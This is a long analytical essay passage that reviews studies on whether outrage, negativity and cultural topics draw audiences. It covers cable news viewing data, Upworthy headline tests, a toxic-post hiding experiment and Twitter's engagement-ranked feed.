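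To separate the two, they used data from smart TVs and set-top boxes that record, second by second, whether a television is on and which channel it shows. They could see whether a household that left Fox News switched to CNN, switched to a film or turned the television off.

A simple comparison of cultural and economic segments would mislead, because channels may schedule them at different hours or give them to different hosts. The study deals with this through fixed effects, which subtract whatever is usual for a given time slot and a given evening. Suppose that on a normal Thursday in June 2019, 80% of the people watching the first quarter-hour of Sean Hannity's show on Fox stay to the end of it, and 84% do so in the second. On June 13 the first quarter-hour is about immigration and the second about taxes, and 83% stay through each. The immigration segment did three points better than usual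 for its slot, and the tax segment did one point worse. An unusually loyal audience that evening would have raised both figures, so it can't explain the difference of four points between them. (The percentages are invented, but Hannity on that date is the study's own example.)

This method would still give wrong estimates if cultural stories were also bigger news. A mass shooting during the program makes the coverage more cultural and more gripping at the same time, and the fixed effects can't correct for that. The method does pass one basic check, since it detects the viewers that channels lose during commercials.

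According to *A very simple explanation for why politics is broken*, switching from entirely cultural to entirely economic coverage reduced viewership by 2.2%, about a sixth of the loss from an advertising break. The drop is small because it combines two opposing effects that partly offset each other.

| Where viewers go | During a cultural segment | During an economic segment |
|---|---|---|
| Another news channel | 10 | 6 |
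| Entertainment, or television off | 60 | 86 |
| Still watching | 930 | 908 |

Economic coverage loses four fewer viewers to other news channels than cultural coverage does, so it is better at drawing viewers from those channels. But it loses 26 more to everything else. A channel paid by the size of its audience would choose cultural coverage, because each lost viewer counts the same wherever they go.

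A candidate would count the four poached people twice, because winning over an opponent's supporter adds one vote and takes one from the other side. That makes eight against 26, so a candidate would still choose culture if voters behaved like the viewers in this example. The real estimate also leaves much of the difference in content unexplained. Giving news channels the same objective as politicians would close 40% of it, according to the 2025 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The business of the culture war* (2025). Noy confirmed in an interview with Grossmann (2025), *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, that campaign advertisements have no equivalent of the second-by-second data. The evidence that economic messages win elections comes from comparing the results of candidates who ran different advertisements, and Noy and Rao themselves call this evidence suggestive.

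The 2.2% is also the effect of adding a little more culture to a schedule that already contains a lot of it. If viewers gradually tire of a topic, the fifth story about immigration should attract fewer people than the first, so culture's average advantage is probably larger. Zaller would expect competent managers to have already added culture until the advantage disappeared. Perhaps they hadn't because events limit what they can cover, or because they care about something besides the size of each night's audience. Cable channels also earn fees from cable operators, and those fees depend partly on how many subscribers would be furious to lose the channel.

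If cable channels focus on culture because they compete with entertainment, they should do so most when little other news is on. Consistent with this, Noy and Rao found that cable channels aired the most cultural coverage, and gained the most viewers from it, when broadcast news was least available. This comparison is less convincing than the one between segments of the same show, because hosts and audiences also change over the day.

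### Cultural topics are not the same as outrage

The 2.2% isn't an estimate of what outrage earns, because both cultural and economic stories can be outraged or calm. A report on the opening of a new mosque is cultural, but it needn't accuse anybody. A story like "Drug company triples price of insulin while executives collect bonuses" counts as economic because it concerns healthcare, and it would make many viewers furious.

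Noy and Rao offer two possible reasons why cultural issues mobilize viewers, and only the first involves anger. Cultural issues may fire people up on behalf of their own side, while economic ones involve tradeoffs and comparisons. Or cultural issues may be easier to follow, which would attract people who pay little attention to politics. Noy also pointed out to Grossmann that much cultural coverage, such as coverage of disputes over films and comedians, resembles entertainment. The viewing data can't separate these explanations. A study could do so by comparing angry and calm treatments of the same topic.

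The topics also hide an important difference between the channels. Rao told Grossmann that they had expected Fox News to talk much more about immigration and MSNBC much more about racial disparities in policing, but the two channels covered roughly the same issues. Fox spent a lot of time arguing that the police were being treated unfairly, while MSNBC spent a lot of time ridiculing Fox's stories about a "war on Christmas". If this description is right, each channel's coverage consisted partly of complaints about what the other side chose to cover. That sounds much more like outrage than the label "cultural" suggests, but the 88 categories don't measure it.

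### What happened before ranked feeds

The second-by-second data come from years when many viewers also used ranked feeds. People who had spent a decade scrolling through arguments about race and gender on Facebook may have learned to want the same from television. The data therefore can't show that viewers in 1996 would have reacted the same way.

The content series is more useful for the earlier period because it goes back to 1968. Broadcast news historically favored economic topics or gave economic and cultural topics roughly equal weight, while cable news emphasized culture much more. The broadcast networks moved toward cable's mix only in the 2010s. Cable's emphasis on culture therefore came first, so cable news can't have been imitating a style that ranked feeds had made popular.

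The networks' later change is harder to interpret. Noy attributes it to growing pressure on the news divisions to make a profit, but ranked feeds spread at the same time, and producers could have learned from them which stories people shared. The change also seems to conflict with CSSLab's *How cable news has diverged from broadcast news*, which reports on more than 13.4 million segments from December 2012 to October 2022. In that study, the three broadcast networks kept covering similar topics in similar language while cable diverged from them. Both findings can be true if the broadcast networks changed in the same way. For example, if all three doubled their crime coverage and used the same neutral language, they would move closer to cable in topics while staying similar to one another and far from cable in language.

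Noy and Rao also examined whom Fox News and MSNBC attracted when they started in 1996. They used the MRI Survey of the American Consumer, a large survey that covers viewing of thousands of shows. From the answers before 1996, they estimated how much news and how much entertainment people tended to watch, given their age, education and other characteristics. They then checked whether the news estimate or the entertainment estimate better predicted who watched cable news afterward.

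Rao told Grossmann that the new cable news channels disproportionately attracted people who had been watching sports and sitcoms and not much news. Neither ranked feeds nor social media could have influenced this, so the result supports the idea that the channels competed with entertainment from the beginning. But the survey behind it compares similar groups and doesn't follow individuals. If men in their fifties watched a lot of sports in 1994 and a lot of Fox in 1999, the Fox viewers might still be the minority of those men who had always watched the news. The result also can't show that cultural coverage attracted viewers, since livelier graphics and more combative hosts arrived at the same time.

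### Using channel numbers to measure influence

Places where many people watch Fox News differ from places where few do, and they probably differed before Fox existed. To measure what the channel changed, researchers use its position in the local cable line-up as an instrument. People who flip through channels from the bottom are more likely to stop at Fox if it is on channel 30 than if it is on channel 60. If cable operators assigned channel numbers for reasons unrelated to local politics, researchers can treat the resulting differences in viewing somewhat as if they had been assigned at random.

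Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) developed this method. They found that channel positions did not correlate with the demographic traits that predict viewing and voting. They also looked at satellite subscribers, who have a different line-up. If cable operators had given Fox low channel numbers in towns that already liked it, satellite subscribers in those towns should have watched more Fox too, but they did not.

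Watching Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its channel position increased the Republican vote share among affected viewers by 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and gradually come to agree with what they watch. In this model, removing Fox from cable would have reduced the Republican vote share by less than half a point in the 2000 presidential election but by more than six points in 2008, before Facebook ranked its feed. However, these estimates measure persuasion rather than anger, and a calm channel could also persuade viewers.

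Cable seems to have influenced people who never watched it, through their local newspapers. HackerNoon's *Media slant is contagious* reproduces a study by Philine Widmer and colleagues that used the same channel data for 2005 to 2008. They trained a model to distinguish Fox's language from that of CNN and MSNBC, and applied it to about 16 million local newspaper articles. Where a low channel number led more people to watch Fox, the newspapers' language became more like Fox's. The papers' own local coverage changed too, so they were not just copying cable stories.

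The most likely reason is that cable had changed readers' views and editors, competing for those readers, followed them. The study measures similarity of language rather than outrage. It is compatible with Hirano and Snyder's finding that the partisan gap between newspapers stayed flat, because a paper can start to write "death tax" instead of "estate tax" while giving both parties the same space. The study also suggests that the usual comparison between places with more and less cable news misses part of the effect, since a newspaper sold in several counties carries the new language into all of them.

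### How the estimate of cable's effect moved

Noy and Rao applied the instrument to two outcomes, the answers to a Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country and the content of campaign advertisements. For both, they subtracted the economic share from the cultural share. A score of −0.29 on the Gallup question means that economic answers led cultural ones by 29 percentage points.

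They used channel numbers to predict how much people in each county watched Fox and MSNBC, then compared the predictions with the two outcomes. Where channel numbers led people to watch more cable news, voters named more cultural problems and politicians ran more cultural advertisements. Fox had larger effects than MSNBC, at least partly because it had a larger audience.

In December 2025, Rao told Grossmann that cable could explain about a third of the national increase since 1996, among both voters and politicians. The slides from July 2026 give far higher figures for 2000 to 2022.

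| | Voters' priorities | Campaign advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2000 | −0.29 | −0.65 |
| Score in 2022 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Estimated 2022 score without Fox News | −0.28 | −0.49 |
| Estimated 2022 score without MSNBC | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| Estimated 2022 score without either | −0.29 | −0.62 |
| Share of the rise due to Fox News | 90% | 68% |
| Share due to MSNBC | 30% | 59% |
| Share due to both together | 106% | 93% |

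The slides call this calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and don't explain why the share changed from a third. Part of the change could come from the size of the total movement. Voters' priorities moved by only nine points between 2000 and 2022, so a cable effect of about nine points explains all of it. The same effect would explain only a third of a 27-point rise, which a different starting year or way of grouping answers could easily produce. Small errors in the estimated effect also change the share a lot when the total is this small. If the true effect were six points, the share would fall from 106% to about 67%.

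But a small base can't explain the figure for advertisements, because their score rose by 52 points. A third of that is about 17 points, while the 2026 estimate of cable's effect is about 49 points. Unless the earlier calculation used a very different measure of the rise, the estimated effect itself must have grown a lot. Relying on either number seems unwise without an explanation.

A share above 100% is possible. It would mean that everything else that happened between 2000 and 2022 pushed voters slightly toward economic concerns, as high inflation in 2022 may well have done. But the separate shares for Fox and MSNBC add up to 120% for voters and 127% for advertisements, more than the shares for both together, so they can't be parts of the same total. The estimates for one channel may include some of the other's effect.

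The calculation also extrapolates a long way. Researchers can use channel numbers to estimate the effect of watching somewhat more or less cable news, but the table estimates what would have happened if Fox and MSNBC had never existed. In that case some viewers would have watched CNN or listened to talk radio, and another company might have started a similar channel. The data are also sparse. Elliott Ash and colleagues, who used channel positions to study Fox's effect on elections, had both ratings and positions for only 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2020, as quoted by Sex, Drugs, Economics (2025). Channel numbers should matter less as people search for shows by name or stream them.

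Politicians may have had their own reasons to campaign on culture. Kellogg Insight's *Why Politicians Keep Campaigning on Culture* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in which voters find economic messages harder to interpret, so candidates turn to cultural ones and become more extreme to stand out from each other. This wouldn't explain why advertisements are more cultural where Fox has a low channel number, but it could explain part of the national rise, in which case cable would account for less of it.

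Grossmann objected that cultural conflict has grown in many democracies without anything like American cable news, which makes particular channels a less likely explanation. Rao replied that cable made the conflict start earlier and spread to more issues in the United States, and that social media extended it elsewhere from about 2010. Rao's explanation is plausible, but it gives social media a large role in other countries, and Americans used the same platforms. It fits the estimate of a third much better than the estimate of 106%.

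### Attacks on the other party, 2012 to 2024

Tracking whom the channels criticize comes closer to measuring outrage than counting topics does. The University of Colorado's *Selling anger* describes how Diego Garcia, Ryan Lewis and Maximilian Rohrer analyzed closed captions from six cable channels between 2012 and 2024. They identified the people mentioned, used Wikipedia to find each person's party, and scored the tone of the 150 words around each name.

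About 60% of the people named were in politics, and more than 75% in election years. The partisan channels increasingly talked about their opponents. In 2024, Fox devoted 60% of its party coverage to Democrats, while MSNBC did the reverse. A Democrat was president, but that can't fully explain the difference because both channels were covering the same government. Fox Business also mentioned Democrats more often than Republicans, and in a more negative tone. CNBC and Bloomberg, which also cover business, were more balanced and less political.

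Tone is an imperfect measure of attack, because a respectful report on a senator's visit to the scene of a massacre could score as negative. Such errors should affect both parties, so they can't easily explain why the partisan channels were harsher on one party. But they make it hard to say how much of the negative coverage was angry.

Garcia believes that social media caused the change because it let the channels easily test what sells, and "anger is very powerful". The study didn't examine causes. Its data start three years after Facebook began ranking posts, so they don't cover the period "15, 20 years ago" when Garcia says the channels behaved differently. Berry and Sobieraj found outrage in every cable episode they coded in 2009, so attacks on opponents can't have begun with the tests Garcia describes, though they may have become more frequent.

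Fox also had a way to test content before social media became important. Rao told Grossmann that the network paid close attention to minute-by-minute ratings, and that hosts and producers reviewed the previous day's show to see which moments had made viewers tune in or leave.

Partisanship on cable did increase during the same years. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Cable News Networks Have Grown More Polarized, Study Finds* describes two studies in which the channels became more extreme while their partisan audiences grew. This could be because producers learned from ranked feeds what to say, because Donald Trump's campaigns gave both sides more to be angry about, or because calmer viewers left cable for streaming and those who stayed wanted more heated coverage. The balance at CNBC and Bloomberg counts against the simplest version of Garcia's theory. Both had access to the same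 social media data as Fox and MSNBC, but their viewers came for market news, and attacks on a political party might have driven many of them away.

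## Experiments on what audiences choose

Television ratings and newspaper sales reflect the day's events as well as the audience's tastes, so a cleaner test is to change the content at random and record what people do. The largest collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and famous for clickbait (headlines that make people curious enough to click). Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the most promising went into a test. The site showed each visitor one of them at random and counted the clicks.

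In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analyzed 22,743 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They registered their hypotheses before they received the data. After they removed tests with only one headline, 12,448 tests remained. These contained 53,699 headlines, which appeared on visitors' screens 205 million times.

In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word reduced it by about 1%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. That increase is useful to a site with hundreds of millions of views, but other differences between headlines affect the click rate far more. In one test, four headlines for the same story about marijuana had click rates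 ranging from 0.58% to 0.94%.

Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, explains that 22% of its tests may not have been properly random. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a faulty server setting probably showed everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. A second team compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks.

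Each Upworthy test compared headlines for the same story, so the results measure a preference for negative wording, not for negative events. Choosing which story to lead with is a bigger decision for an editor, and the Upworthy data can't show how well the more negative story would do.

### Sad words, angry words and moral words

Robertson and colleagues also tested words associated with specific emotions. The table shows how much the odds of a click changed when the share of each kind of word in a headline rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between headlines.

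| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative | +1.5% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | 0.0% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Positive | −0.8% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Moral | −2.4% |

The researchers had predicted that anger and fear would both increase clicks, but neither did. Their formal test for anger was inconclusive because they had decided in advance to treat an effect as zero only if it was certain to be smaller than 0.1%. But the plausible range for anger's effect is about −0.3% to +0.2%, so angry words clearly had much less effect than negative words in general.

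Moral words reduced clicks by more than negative words increased them, and negative words increased clicks less when a headline also contained moral words. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that outrage sells, since outrage is moral anger.

In exploratory analyses, however, Robertson and colleagues scored headlines for 24 combinations of emotions and found that higher scores for "outrage" were associated with higher click rates. The psychological scheme they used defines outrage as anger plus surprise, so a headline can score high without accusing anyone. The word list for surprise also matched human judgments less well than the list for anger. With 24 combinations tested, a few were likely to show an association by chance.

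The bigger problem is that word lists can miss outrage as well as flag it where there is none. One Upworthy headline asked readers to imagine a boss trying to silence an employee who had been raped at work. The headline plainly expresses outrage, but "raped" was the only word in it that matched the list of negative words. Its click rate was 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for an alternative about supporting the troops. A single example proves little, especially as the two headlines also differ in how much they reveal, but it shows how an outraged headline could do well without any effect appearing in the anger row.

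The Upworthy tests are therefore strong evidence that readers slightly preferred negative wording, but weak evidence for or against a preference for outrage. Upworthy's readers were also unusual, because the site advertised itself as positive and found many of them through social media.

### Physical reactions in 17 countries

People may react to news before they make any decision, such as whether to click. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, measured these reactions in 1,156 people in 17 countries, from Ghana to Sweden. Earlier research had relied mostly on small groups in English-speaking countries. Each participant watched seven television reports while sensors recorded their heart rate and the changes in sweat that accompany arousal. According to Warren (2019), in *People's responses to news clips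 suggest there is a greater market*, five were international BBC reports, on subjects such as a war crimes investigation and the release of gorillas into the wild. The other two were local, one positive and one negative.

On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative reports. However, roughly two in five showed no such bias or reacted more to positive news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019). The differences between individuals had little to do with their country. *Negativity biases and political ideology*, from the same project, found no strong link between negativity bias and left-right ideology either, although some American research had suggested that conservatives react more to negative images.

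The figure of two in five probably exaggerates how much people differ. Seven short clips give a noisy estimate of one person's bias, because people also sweat when they shift in their chair or think of something stressful. If everyone had the same bias, a quarter as large as the typical measurement error, about 40% would still appear to have no bias or the opposite one. Some of the variation is surely real, but finding out how much would require measuring the same people repeatedly. Similarly, the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* notes that the bias wasn't statistically significant in every country, but this could easily happen by chance with only about 68 people in each national sample.

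A rise in arousal could reflect outrage, fear or pity, and it doesn't show that people would choose to watch. *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* found that 91% of pandemic stories in major American outlets were negative in tone, against 54% in major English-language sources elsewhere. If people everywhere react to bad news in much the same way, their reactions can't explain most of that gap. American readers strongly preferred the negative stories, but they may have learned that preference from the news they were used to.

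### What people say and what they read

Trussler and Soroka (2013), in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, tested whether people who complain that the news is too negative avoid negative stories. They told about a hundred students at McGill University in Montreal that the experiment would track their eye movements while they watched television news. First, supposedly to calibrate the equipment, the students were told to pick stories to read from a web page of recent Canadian political news. The eye tracking was a pretense, and the researchers wanted to see which headlines the students clicked.

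Each student saw 30 headlines and read about three stories. The 2013 draft gives selection rates of 10.5% for negative stories, 9.1% for neutral ones and 8.5% for positive ones. But dividing stories read by stories shown in the same table gives 9.5%, 11.0% and 8.5%, which would make neutral stories the most popular. After adjustment for topic and place on the page, the more positive a story was, the fewer readers it attracted, but the effect was only marginally significant.

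Tone made no difference to whether students read stories about policy. Among stories about political strategy, the statistical model predicts that students would read 8.6% of the negative ones and 4.8% of the positive ones. The negative strategy stories included "Robo-calls worse than Watergate, dirty trickster says", a headline close to outrage, while many of the positive ones reported good polls for a party. Students may therefore have been choosing scandals over polls, regardless of tone.

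In Trussler and Soroka's experiment, Canadian students preferred negative stories but foreign students did not. Trussler and Soroka conclude that people read bad political news partly because it is useful to them, since merely entertaining stories should have attracted both groups. A taste for outrage could also explain the difference, because people get angry more easily at politicians who govern them.

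The survey at the end asked whether the media were too negative and cynical about politicians. Students who agreed were no less likely to pick negative stories. This looks like the gap between stated and revealed preference in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato chip example, but the students read only 315 stories in total, too few to detect anything but a strong link. The students may not be contradicting themselves, either, since somebody can think that newspapers print too many attacks on politicians and still want to read one about a rigged election.

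### Magazine covers and tabloid television

Sales data from before ranked feeds show a similar taste for bad news. *Bad News Sells* (Arango-Kure, Garz and Rott, 2014) examined the covers of three German news magazines, *Der Spiegel*, *Stern* and *Focus*, from 1997 to 2009. Issues with explicitly negative political or economic covers sold more copies, even after adjustment for many other influences on sales, including the weather. *Reactions to News Content* (Soroka, 2014) describes the same pattern in newsstand sales of the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*. Newsstand sales are useful evidence because they reflect people deciding whether to buy an issue, while subscribers get the magazine whatever is on the cover.

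Nobody assigned these covers at random. When a bank collapses, editors put it on the cover and people buy magazines to learn what happened. They might have bought just as many with a neutral cover. A negative cover also doesn't necessarily express outrage.

In an experiment reported in *Packaging Television News* (2000), Grabe, Zhou and colleagues showed people the same stories in a standard version and in a tabloid version with added music, sound effects and slow motion. The tabloid version made viewers more aroused and attentive, but they rated the standard one as more believable and informative.

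Mutz and Reeves (2005) tested something closer to outrage in *The New Videomalaise*. They hired actors to play candidates for Congress in two versions of a televised discussion. The candidates made the same arguments in both, but were polite in one and rude in the other, interrupting and raising their voices. The rude version aroused viewers more and reduced their trust in politicians.

Viewers can rate a program as poor and uninformative and still watch it every night, which does no harm to a broadcaster paid by the size of its audience. But the low quality ratings suggest that some of the attention that music and shouting attract is involuntary.

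### Hiding toxic posts

The best experiment on hostile content took place on social media. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen half of the participants, without telling them, and did so for six weeks.

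A program estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive somebody out of a discussion. The extension hid every text with an estimate above 0.3, which removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The experiment therefore measured the effect of removing most toxic text.

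| Outcome | Change per day | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9% |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes | +22% |
| Toxicity of users' own writing on Facebook | | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own writing on Twitter | | −25% |

An index of all the engagement measures fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, and the platforms lost an estimated $440 in advertising revenue over the whole experiment. Still, a 9% loss of viewing time would matter a lot to a company with billions of users. Participants added at least as much time on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, as they cut from Facebook, so a platform that removed toxic posts might send people to a competitor.

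The extension never hid participants' own posts, but those posts became less toxic when participants had fewer insults to answer. This suggests that some hostile posts are reactions to other hostile posts.

Having less to read probably doesn't fully explain why people left. When the extension hid a post, it also removed the visible comments and, on Twitter, any later replies in the thread. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that the mix of topics barely changed and that another large experiment altered Facebook feeds without reducing time spent. They also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people in which nothing was hidden. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points, or 18%, more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing by doing so.

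The extension also took about 0.4 seconds to hide a typical toxic post on Twitter. Most people probably didn't notice, because browsers usually load posts before the user reaches them, but a slower page could itself discourage people from using the site. The AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment to test this. Based on a pilot, the researchers expected no effect, and they planned to adjust their earlier results if they found one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' abstract, revised in May 2026, still reports that users spent less time on the site and saw less content and fewer advertisements.

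It is harder to tell whether hiding toxic posts made people better off. If engagement shows what people want, hiding the posts made them worse off. The survey experiment asked participants how much money they would need to read more posts of the same kind. They seemed to ask for more after a hateful post than after a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They also found the hateful post less entertaining. For a post with swearing but no hate, they asked for no more than for a milder version, and they found it more entertaining. So people open the comments under some posts they would rather not have seen, but other posts that count as toxic do them no apparent harm.

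Toxicity only partly overlaps with outrage. A friendly joke full of swear words can score as toxic, while a measured article accusing the mayor of letting families burn would not. The comments under that article might be both toxic and outraged. Still, this experiment comes closer to studying outrage than the Upworthy tests do, because most insults have a target.

### Posts about political opponents

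The largest effects come from studies of sharing, which are also the hardest to interpret. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the other party about twice as often as posts about their own. Each additional word referring to the other side, such as the name of one of its politicians, was associated with 67% higher odds of a share. Such words also strongly predicted Facebook's "angry" reaction, so the study is better evidence about outrage than a count of negative words.

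An increase of 67% per word is far larger than Upworthy's 2.3%, perhaps partly because sharing is public. Robertson and colleagues note that people share partly to show which group they belong to, so anger may matter more for what they pass on than for what they read in private. A Democrat who would rather read about gardening may still share an attack on a Republican senator because friends will see it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* extends the pattern to links people post from news sites.

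Another reason is that nobody assigned these posts at random, and both platforms ranked them. Suppose users share 2% of the political posts they see, whoever the posts are about. If the ranking system shows an attack on the other party to 10,000 people and a post about the author's own party to 5,000, the attack gets 200 shares and the other post gets 100, even though users have no preference for the attack. The system may have shown the attack more widely because earlier users responded to similar posts, so taste could still play a part, but share counts can't separate its effect from that of ranking. Politicians also tend to attack when something dramatic has happened, and people might have shared any post about that event.

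### The audience for good news

Soroka and Krupnikov, in *The Increasing Viability of Good News*, argue that news sellers have room to become more positive. Both had spent years studying why negative information gets more attention, so their optimism partly corrects their own earlier work. They argue that bad news attracts less attention over time because people notice what is unusual, and after weeks of disaster a cheerful story is unusual. They add that people differ in how much bad news they want, and that technology lets each person find a mixture that suits them.

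Their evidence for the first point comes from more than 300,000 television news stories over about thirty years and about 62,000 newspaper stories from 2020. Network news repeatedly became very negative and then returned to mildly negative. In 2020, pandemic coverage began bleakly and became less negative during March, while other news was clearly positive for about two months. Coverage of the Black Lives Matter protests lost half its negativity after two weeks, although the problems behind the protests remained.

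These figures describe what outlets published, so they are only indirect evidence of what audiences wanted. Editors may have tired of the subject before readers did, or coverage may have become less bleak because it moved from a death to legislation. A return to mildly negative news is also weak evidence about outrage, which can continue after grief and fear fade.

Technology that matches news to people's preferences can find outrage for those who want it, as well as good news.

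### How large and how uneven the taste is

People reading in private seem to have only a small taste for outrage on average. Angry words did not measurably increase Upworthy's clicks, and removing most toxic text reduced time on Facebook by about a minute per user per day. Noy and Rao's estimate from cable television, a 2.2% difference in viewership between cultural and economic coverage, is of similar size, though it concerns topics rather than anger. Outrage probably affects commenting and sharing more strongly, which matters for ranked feeds because their formulas can give a reply or a share many times the weight of a click.

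Only the German magazine sales and the two television experiments clearly predate ranked feeds. They show that bad news sold and that rudeness aroused viewers before any algorithm could have influenced their reactions, but none measured how much anger increased the audience. By the time of the later experiments, many participants had used ranked feeds for years, and those feeds may have partly shaped their tastes. The drop in toxic writing after only six weeks of seeing less toxic content suggests this.

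The variation in this taste between people is less certain than its average size. The physiological study found that reactions to negative news vary widely, but some of that variation is measurement error, and no comparable study has measured anger. The Upworthy archive can't show how readers differ because it contains only totals for each headline. An average effect of zero could mean that nobody cares about angry words, or that each angry word makes 20% of readers 8% more likely to click and the other 80% 2% less likely. In the second case, an editor who saw only the totals would have no reason to write angrier headlines, but a ranking algorithm that could identify the 20% could get more clicks by showing them angry ones.

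## What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Share counts reflect both what people like and what a platform showed them. To separate the two, researchers compare the posts in a person's ranked feed with the posts the same person would have seen at that moment without ranking. The person's tastes, the accounts they follow, and everything other people have already posted are the same in both cases. If the posts in the ranked feed are angrier, the platform's selection must be the reason.

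This is a bit like comparing a front page with a random sample of the stories filed that day. The comparison would show the editor's preferences, but not whether reporters had already learned to file what the editor likes.

### Ten tweets from each feed

Smitha Milli and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter several times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the top of each person's ranked feed while an overlay temporarily hid it. At the same time, the researchers fetched the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

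Participants then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed together in random order. For every tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and whether its author expressed hostility toward political opponents. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

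| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

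Twitter's ranking amplified anger about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. In the Upworthy result, by contrast, sad words increased clicks and angry words had no effect. This could be because Upworthy counted clicks, while Twitter's formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people may reply to things they would never click on for pleasure.

The raw shares are less dramatic than the standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological ones. For hostility toward opponents, the figures were 46% and 38%. So ranking added roughly one angry tweet to every ten political ones, and about five of the ten would have been angry anyway. (These are shares of political tweets, so they leave out any change in how much of the feed was political.)

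Readers' judgments of anger could be biased, since a Democrat may mistake a Republican's ordinary complaint for fury. Milli and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets' text, and found effects in the same direction. GPT-4 has its own biases and couldn't see pictures, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a partisan reader.

People felt more of all four emotions with the ranked feed, including happiness, so the feed seems to have been more emotional in general as well as angrier. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back.

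The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's American users as a whole. They also read only the top ten tweets of each feed, while another audit found that people view about 30 in a session. The results were similar for the top five tweets, but this can't show what happens further down the feed.

### What readers said they wanted

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by revealed preference, users prefer it. The survey measured stated preference by asking participants whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" each one they saw. Overall, they rated tweets in the ranked feed very slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

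Some of the lower ratings may reflect a dislike of hearing from opponents, angry or not, so they are not clear evidence that people don't want the anger. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The share from the reader's own side barely differed, at 50% in the ranked feed and 48% in the chronological one.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were less angry, less partisan, less hostile and happier than those in Twitter's.

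Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also became less partisan mainly by showing fewer tweets from the other side, so it might narrow the range of politics people see. On this evidence, people object less to outrage in general than to outrage directed at their own side, and a platform that asked users what they wanted would still show them a lot of outrage.

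Tweets could get only three possible scores, so ties were common. If a reader said "yes" to 14 tweets, only ten fit in the feed, and the tie-break determined which four to drop. When the researchers changed the simulation to break ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. Readers' satisfaction, measured by their own ratings, stayed the same because the swapped tweets had equal scores.

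The simulation is exploratory and drew on only twenty tweets, about half of them included because Twitter's formula had already picked them. A real platform could search thousands of posts and might find polite opponents whom people are happy to read.

### Which accounts gained

In 2023, Elon Musk was both Twitter's owner and its most prominent user. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the same data to see which accounts ranking had helped. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 had each account in their feed.

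Musk appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. The next biggest increases were for right-wing commentators and provocateurs, such as the Hodgetwins (up 39) and Jack Posobiec (up 32), and for accounts that post curiosities and viral clips. The biggest drops were for the satirical site *The Onion* (down 43), the Associated Press (down 40) and the *New York Times* (down 33).

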